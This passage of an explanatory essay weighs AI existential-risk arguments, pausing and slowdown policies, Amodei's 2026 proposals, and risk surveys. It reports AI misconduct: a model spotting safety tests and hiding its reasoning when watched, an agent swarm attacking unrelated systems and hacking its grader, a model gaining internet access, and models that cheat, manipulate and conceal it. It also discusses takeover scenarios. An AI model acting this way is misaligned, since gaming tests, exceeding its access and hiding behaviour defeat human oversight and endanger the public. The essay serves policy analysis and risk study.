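Holders of either account could accept the first two claims. They disagree about how much a slowdown would achieve, which depends on how fast researchers can make progress on alignment. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a solution in any given year. Two extra years would give them a 51% chance. If the yearly chance were 3%, two extra years would give them only about a 6% chance, and they would need 23 years to reach 50%.

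Amodei's hope that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk fits the first of these figures. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is closer to the second. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

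### The United States and China

Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is only about six months. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop others, someone else would catch up within a couple of years.

Holders of both accounts therefore want the United States and China to cooperate. MIRI suggests that the two governments start by jointly promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. According to Amodei, the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to improve safety on its own, since China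 does not yet seem determined to race.

Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to China, while trying to reach an understanding with China on safety. Chip controls protect the lead that allows American companies to slow down. But they could also give Chinese leaders more reason to race by convincing them that the United States is determined to win. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but doubts that describing the situation in such adversarial terms will lead to good results.

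The two accounts give different advice if China refuses to cooperate. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If that failed, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This makes sense if a slower, more careful winner has a reasonable chance of keeping control of its AI. If it has almost none, beating China is no better than losing to it, which is why MIRI's treaty would allow its members to stop a superintelligence project by force.

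### Amodei's proposals through 2026

Amodei made four sets of proposals in 2026, each stronger than the last. Throughout, he believed that careful developers and sensible governments could keep the risks very small.

In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommended starting with transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Anthropic had already supported such laws in California and New York. Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had not asked for more. A few years earlier, Anthropic could see that dangers were coming but not what form they would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with the company's own safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could easily take up 95% of the effort.

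This approach relies on the dangers becoming visible while there is still time to respond. If the default account is true, the most important danger may stay hidden, because a developer can publish only what it knows. Transparency would still help if it led to a halt, for example by revealing a near miss that frightened governments into acting.

By June, the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview had convinced Amodei that the dangers were visible, and he expected biological risks and then loss of control to follow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before carrying passengers. It proposes that qualified outsiders test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government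 should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this proposal went further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. MIRI's treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the framework's computing threshold. Anthropic listed several ways to stop an unsafe release, from fines to a ban on further models, but left open whether an agency could use them directly or would have to go to court.

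The comparison with aircraft works only if inspectors can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could recognise about half of its safety tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if evaluators found a significant risk, or if they lacked time or access. It is unclear whether the agency could act if evaluators had enough time and access but still could not determine whether the model was safe. On the default account, this would be the usual result.

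Inspection before release is also enough only if little can go wrong earlier. By September, Amodei was worried about development itself. Progress had sped up, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

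He therefore proposed that developers slow down in three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to begin setting standards themselves because laws take time. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to admit evaluators on similar terms, while Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right."

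In November, Amodei turned these ideas into principles for American law. They include risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and government power to block training as well as release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared this rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

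The waiting period is based on the beliefs that the greatest danger comes from AI improving AI faster than people can study it, and that a few months are enough to learn what matters about a new model. The second belief is doubtful because Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians, and the uncertainty is large. A delay this short would be useful if developers are close to a solution, but would help very little if they need decades. If the agency could extend the wait indefinitely, though, it could turn the rule into a partial halt.

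Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough. On the circumstance account, much of the care companies take to avoid lawsuits would also help prevent a catastrophe, but on the default account, a company could fix every fault that had cost it money and still lose control of a superintelligence.

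### The pauses of 2026

Some companies slowed down without waiting for a law. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted more time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, the company will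 wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using a model, Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it as AI research became automated, because it would apply again to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four.

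A delay of two or three days would barely help in the view of someone who thinks researchers need decades. On the circumstance account, how Anthropic uses the delay matters more than how long it lasts. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time.

Outsiders will find the delay hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough. It had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before selling its shares to the public, so the blogger accepts that the company did postpone something. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of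 the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the whole approach. He compares developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who does not know where the edge is and, in his view, ought to stop. In September he likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure. The comparison is apt if developers cannot tell when they are close to catastrophe. If Amodei is right that current models reveal a great deal about how alignment fails, slowing down gives developers a better chance of recognising the danger in time.

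### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders hoped to make AI safer by building it themselves. Amodei calls their strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that precautions are practical and competition then pushes others to adopt them. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. OpenAI's decision to admit outside evaluators shows that a practice can spread from one company to another.

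An example with invented figures shows why this strategy makes more sense on one account than on the other. Suppose a superintelligence has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless developer builds it and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If all the developers are careless, the risk is 60%. Now suppose a careful company joins them and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, but also speeds up the race, which adds two percentage points to the risk from each developer's system. The overall risk still falls to about 45%. The company would do more harm than good only if it added more than about 17 points.

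If careless developers fail 95% of the time and careful ones 93%, a careful company that joins the race raises the total risk from 95% to about 96%, because it speeds up the race and its care barely lowers the risk. On the default account, a company that takes safety seriously should therefore stay out of the race and argue for a halt.

The effect on the race is hard to measure. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so little is gained when competitors copy them. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever comes to believe nobody can build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out.

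A respected company may also make a dangerous activity look acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who grants that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried. He thinks their sincerity makes the harm worse, because if worried people are willing to build AI, everyone else can feel free to do so. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, though he too would prefer that nobody worked towards superintelligence.

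On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also point to its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Some signers were safety researchers, while others want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have wanted the company to make the same changes.

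Anthropic's position gives its warnings more weight. A government may take a call for slower development more seriously when it comes from someone who would lose money as a result, and the July letter attracted attention because its signers build the technology. Someone who holds the default account can value this influence and still think it is too small to make up for a faster race.

### The charge of regulatory capture

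Other critics doubt that the companies would lose money. They see the proposals as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He used the phrase again for Amodei's November plan. Albergotti, who reported the first accusation, thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but people can sincerely support rules that also help them.

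According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the companies already at the frontier will write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Anthropic's framework partly addresses the first point, because its thresholds exempt small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare them. But a company that grew past the thresholds would suddenly face costs that its established rivals had already learned to manage. It is less clear that the waiting period would favor the leading companies, because it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and so might slow the company in front more than one catching up.

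The framework would let developers challenge officials in court and could restrict officials to acting on a short list of violations. These limits make abuse of power harder, but they also make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly. The right balance depends on how likely the next model is to be dangerous, so people who disagree about that risk will also disagree about how much power to give the regulator.

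The charge has less force against a halt. The leading companies would lose the most under MIRI's treaty, since they could not train another frontier model while it lasted. Pacing would let them continue towards superintelligence, and they would have to persuade the public that they were the right people to build it.

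## Estimating the risk and choosing a response under uncertainty

Two people can both put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and still want different policies. One may be certain that a superintelligence would be fatal, but think there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build one. The other may be sure that someone will build one and expect it to be safe unless rivalry gets out of hand, which they think has a 10% chance of happening. The first would try to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while the second would try to reduce the rivalry. A survey that collected only their probability estimates would show them as agreeing.

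### What the surveys ask

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%.

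The question left open whether anyone would build a superintelligence, how quickly, and under what rules, so the researchers had to forecast politics as well as technology. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 figure that comes closer to *P*(actual): 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. This removes the uncertainty about whether such AI will be built, but it still doesn't show how much the respondents thought better conditions would help.

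Estimates from well-known individuals have the same problem. Scher and colleagues also cite 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Amodei's figure is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a war or a dictator's use of an obedient system.

Changing the conditions in the question might greatly change the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused the 2023 question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The added word may have led people to set aside regulations and pauses that the researchers had assumed. But the audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier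 survey, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the wording.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to see which beliefs it depends on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith does not sort the premises into technology and conditions, but his reasons for the probabilities suggest the sorting in the last column.

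| Premise | Probability | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Technology |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Both |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Technology, and partly conditions |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Conditions, and partly technology |
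| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Both |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%.

The third premise is the closest to the default account. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. He was less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well in the situations it met, since developers could also limit its abilities and watch what it did. Even here, circumstances matter, because a company is more tempted to release an unsafe system when its rivals are about to release theirs.

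Competition matters more to the fourth premise. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning, and thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid losses of a trillion dollars. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and compared the problem to climate change. He expected the least responsible developers to use dangerous systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world might still recover and fix the problem. But the people trying to fix it would be at a disadvantage if safe systems were slower or less capable than unsafe ones.

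Carlsmith's estimate of the risk rises from 5% to about 10% if his first two premises are true, meaning that people can build such systems and want to. The 10% is the product of his probabilities for the other four premises. A defender of the default account who put each of those four at 95% would get 81%.

Someone could also accept all of Carlsmith's figures and still think better conditions would remove most of the risk. If, for illustration, close international cooperation reduced the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises to 20% each, the total would fall from about 5% to 0.8%. Someone who thought no feasible cooperation would change those two probabilities much would still get about 5%.

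Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but did not publish new figures for each premise. He had never treated the original figures as precise. When he tried lower and higher values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He described the calculation as a lower bound because AI systems could disempower humanity even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system even if it did not look attractive to use.

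### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could avoid destruction. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
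- **Oversight:** some systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

They treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is then the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They work this out for several imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success:

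| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Moderate disagreements about each layer become very large when multiplied together. The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, and their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

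The first story is about technology, and the second is almost entirely about conditions. Alignment is mainly technical, although Cappelen and colleagues think AI systems might be more willing to coexist with people who treated them well. Oversight needs both good tools and institutions that use them.

To estimate the risk once someone has built extremely powerful AI, we can leave out the two plateaus and multiply only the probabilities of the last two failures. This gives 30% for the alignment fan and 72% for the cultural plateau fan. The cultural plateau fan's view is much closer to the default account, and a ban would lower their total more. But neither figure shows whether alignment and oversight would work better without a race. To compare *P*(actual) with *P*(best), each person would have to fill in the last two rows twice, once for the conditions they expect and once for the best feasible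 ones.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. They consider a ban difficult because every country would have to join and each would gain by continuing development. They also doubt that oversight would work, because it would have to last for thousands of years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one fatal failure in 3,000 years is about 95%. A society that kept its systems safe would also be tempted to build more powerful ones, as developers have done so far.

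This long period makes their totals hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which end in 2070. Their definition of destruction also excludes cases where AI systems rule humanity but leave people free to run their own lives. The definition of existential catastrophe used here includes such rule if it is permanent.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that Cappelen and colleagues might have missed some ways to survive. For instance, many superintelligences might exist at once, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. If the list is incomplete, the method gives an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that they have missed much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably not. Carlsmith's method,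 by contrast, tends to leave out ways for things to go wrong.

### Estimates that name their conditions

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 is unusual because it gives different levels of risk for different ways of developing AI. In his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he put the chance of a takeover at roughly even. He did not expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the risk would be much lower, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

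Christiano's main reason is that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to hide it better, and he thinks no available remedy is dependable yet. This mechanism would affect any developer that used the same methods, which fits the default account. But he also wants developers to slow down and agree on safety standards, and he expects this to reduce the risk considerably.

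His warning is also about speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade. He thinks AI research could speed up similarly, although it is messier and depends more on computing power. If it did, developers would have less time to find out whether their remedies worked.

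Christiano stresses that any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures are compatible with the coin-flip estimate because they allowed for the responses he expected, while the coin-flip estimate assumed the fastest path. He had also become more worried in the meantime, raising his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds over two months.

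*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of conditions more systematically. In late 2025, 272 experts rated each of 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, first as if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and then as if they adopted practical safeguards. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons.

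Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, only five remained above 10%. Competition between developers or states fell from 16.6% to below 10%. Dangerous capabilities, the highest at 21.5%, stayed above 10%, as did the centralisation of power. On average, the experts expected safeguards to reduce the risks considerably but not to make AI safe, since all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

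A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone. The results therefore give little guidance about extinction. The dangerous-capabilities category includes misuse as well as misaligned systems, and safeguards that experts consider practical may fall well short of the best feasible ones.

### Where people disagree

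In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the beliefs that separate optimists from pessimists. They took transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises. They sorted the premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements.

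The arguments about existential risk led to 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these (82%), the two conclusions were inconsistent. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

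| Kind of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests therefore disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and less about current facts or what would be good. Two of them, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

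Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people may not state the beliefs that persuade them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but most of the comparison relies on the judgement of language models. The study also cannot show how many people hold each account, because it would class strong supporters of either as pessimists.

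Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey that asked them to assume AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of different scenarios. These included a takeover by a single hostile superintelligence, a catastrophic failure of many systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence, a permanent loss of some human influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, war, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

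Since entering the field, 69% of these researchers had become less inclined to expect a takeover by a single superintelligence. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had not seen models that could work independently for a day or attack outside computers. But it shows that many specialists already took both accounts seriously.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises a later survey by Field, who found two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and rates the risk low, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and rates the risk high. Part of the difference came from how familiar the experts were with the main ideas in AI safety. Learning these ideas could lead people to see a real danger, but people who already feared AI may also have been more likely to read about them.

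### Why the risk has no fixed shares

It is hard to say what percentage of the risk comes from the technology and what percentage from the race, just as it is hard to divide responsibility between the tyres and the ice when a car with bald tyres skids off an icy bend. Either good tyres or a dry road would have prevented the crash, so in one sense each cause was responsible for all of it.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% when alignment is unsolved and developers are racing, and zero if either condition is removed. Solving alignment would remove all 60 percentage points, and so would ending the race. Adding the two effects would give 120 points, twice the actual risk. If instead either condition were enough on its own to cause catastrophe, removing only one would not prevent it, so each would appear to contribute nothing.

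Even when each remedy helps only partly, the shares depend on the order in which we remove the causes. Here is another invented case:

| | Developers race | They don't race |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment unsolved** | 80% | 30% |
| **Alignment solved** | 20% | 5% |

Ending the race lowers the risk by 50 points if it happens first, but by only 15 if researchers have already solved alignment. We could assign the race the average, 32.5 points, as a way of dividing up the total, but no actual policy would lower the risk by that amount. The causes also affect each other, because ending the race gives researchers more time to solve alignment.

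A survey that allows only one main cause can hide the view that a catastrophe would require several. Kauk asked 241 language models to estimate the risk and choose exactly one main cause of a catastrophe. The choices included the inherent difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, and competition that leads people to use unsafe AI. The median risk estimate was 10%. Of the answers, 88% named the first cause and 10% named the second. The instructions acknowledged that causes could interact, but there was no option for a disaster that needed both. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written about AI, so they add little independent evidence.

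It is more useful to ask how far the risk would fall if people took a particular step. Comparing *P*(actual) with *P*(best) measures this, and unlike the question about shares, this question has an answer even if the causes interact.

### A choice between racing, slowing down and halting

Cappelen and colleagues likewise suggest that when we choose between strategies, the risk under each one may matter more than a single overall probability. The following example applies this idea to three responses. Its numbers are invented, and for simplicity it assumes that exactly one of the two accounts is true.

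| Response | Risk if the default account is true | Risk if the circumstance account is true |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 95% | 50% |
| A careful joint slowdown | 90% | 5% |
| A halt | 10% | 10% |

Let *q* be the probability someone gives to the default account. The overall risks are then:

- racing: 0.5 + 0.45*q*
- slowdown: 0.05 + 0.85*q*
- halt: 0.1

The slowdown is safer than racing for any value of *q*, but the benefit shrinks from 45 points when *q* is 0 to 5 points when *q* is 1. The choice between a slowdown and a halt is harder. On risk alone, a halt is better whenever *q* is above about 6%, because wrongly rejecting the default account is so dangerous.

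A halt also has costs, such as delaying new medicines and giving governments more power over research. Let *k* be how much more a halt costs than a slowdown, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. If *k* is 0.05, the extra cost is as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. The halt is better when:

0.05 + 0.85*q* > 0.1 + *k*

which means that *q* must be greater than (*k* + 0.05) / 0.85. If *k* is 0.05, the threshold is about 12%, and if *k* is 0.2, it is about 29%. A person who gave the default account a 20% chance would choose a halt in the first case and a slowdown in the second. With these figures, then, someone can think the default account is probably false and still favour a halt.

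However, the conclusion depends on the inputs, and several of them favour the halt. The 10% figure is based on the assumption that governments can maintain a halt until it is safe to end it. If instead a halt has an even chance of breaking down into a race, and otherwise carries no risk, then attempting one carries half the risk of racing, or 0.25 + 0.225*q*. The threshold then rises to 40% when *k* is 0.05 and 64% when *k* is 0.2.

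The 90% risk for a slowdown under the default account is based on the assumption that developers almost never discover the danger in time. If a slowdown gave them an even chance of discovering it and then halting, that risk would fall to 50%. They would also accept the losses from a halt only when they needed one. The threshold would then be 21% or 45%, depending on *k*. Amodei expects careful developers to notice signs of danger, while MIRI thinks a dangerous system could pass every test they had.

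| Assumption | Halt is better if *q* exceeds (*k* = 0.05) | Halt is better if *q* exceeds (*k* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12% | 29% |
| A halt has an even chance of collapsing into a race | 40% | 64% |
| A slowdown has an even chance of revealing the danger in time | 21% | 45% |

People will also disagree about *k*. Someone who cares about all future generations will see even a halt of several decades as a small loss compared with extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will give more weight to those who would die during the halt from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. If a halt gave governments enough power to create a permanent dictatorship, that outcome would belong in the 10%, since it would be an existential catastrophe.

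The available options also depend on who is choosing. A company can stop its own work but cannot create a joint slowdown alone, and if its rivals carry on, the risk may stay close to the figure for racing. The example also leaves out how much a government would dislike losing to a rival, which is the main reason a real government might race.

Existing surveys don't include estimates of the risk under different conditions, so they can't be used to find *q*. Anyone using this method has to judge the evidence about training and testing directly. Writing the numbers down can still help, because two people who favour different policies may find that they agree about alignment and disagree only about whether a treaty would last.

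### Responses that reduce one danger and increase another

In the invented example, slowing down lowers the risk under both accounts. But some responses lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk from the people who control it.

Alignment itself may increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues, as Nielsen does, that an obedient superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. A system that nobody can steer may seize power for its own purposes, but it is of little use to a would-be dictator, who needs it to carry out a plan reliably. The more precisely developers can control a system, the more useful it becomes for both good and bad plans.

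They find this trade-off in several existing techniques. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful, including to someone with harmful aims. Developers also train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users often find ways around the refusals. Another technique changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal patterns of activity, and developers can use it to make the model more or less honest. Even corrigibility has this drawback, because whoever gains control of a system that accepts correction can give it new aims.

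How much danger a technique adds depends on who can use it. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it, but the more powerful methods require retraining the model or reaching its internal workings. When companies publish their models' internal settings, everyone gets that access. Publication also lets independent researchers study the models and makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it could reduce some risks while increasing others.

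Whether better alignment lowers the total risk depends on the initial risk of an AI takeover. Suppose it cuts the chance of a takeover from 40% to 10% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 20%. If we treat these outcomes as mutually exclusive, the total risk falls from 45% to 30%. If the chance of a takeover had been only 10% and fell to zero, the same increase in the chance of misuse would raise the total from 15% to 20%. The more likely the default account is to be true, the stronger the case for accepting some extra risk of misuse.

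Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is unavoidable, because a system could serve the interests of everyone affected, rather than just its owner, and keep those goals when users tried to change them. They also identify measures that should reduce both dangers, such as easing competition, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and making developers liable for harm. But they expect institutions to have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because the quality of institutions makes little difference once a system has both the power and the goal to overthrow humanity.

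Preventing an accident can also make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system that could destroy a small city, and a safety measure that stops it. Because nothing happens, nobody demands a ban. Developers then build a stronger system, which gets past the safety measure and destroys humanity. If a ban is humanity's best hope, a serious accident at the right time might prevent more deaths than it caused. Cappelen and colleagues do not suggest causing accidents, or letting every one happen. They want people to be ready to turn an accident or a near miss into support for a ban. On the circumstance account, preventing the accident is much more clearly right, because developers who investigate a near miss can use what they learn to make the next system safer.

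Another such response is to merge the competing projects into one, perhaps under a group of governments. This would end the race among its members and let them take as long as they needed, as the circumstance account recommends. But whoever ran the project might gain control of the only superintelligence. In Saeri and colleagues' study, safeguards brought the danger from competition below 10% but left the danger from centralised power above 10%.

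If a single project's system turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have one strong enough to resist it, either. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which every superintelligence has the same chance of being aligned. If that chance is 60%, a world with one superintelligence has a 60% chance of survival. In a world with many, about 60% would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, people might keep roughly 60% of the world's resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a 40% chance of losing everything.

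The guarantee disappears if the systems fight, or if the misaligned ones can easily kill everyone despite the aligned ones. The aligned systems might also be weaker because of the measures taken to make them safe. As Amodei warns, the systems might all share the same flaw. On the default account, almost none would be aligned whether or not the projects merged, so merging would help only if the combined project then stopped.
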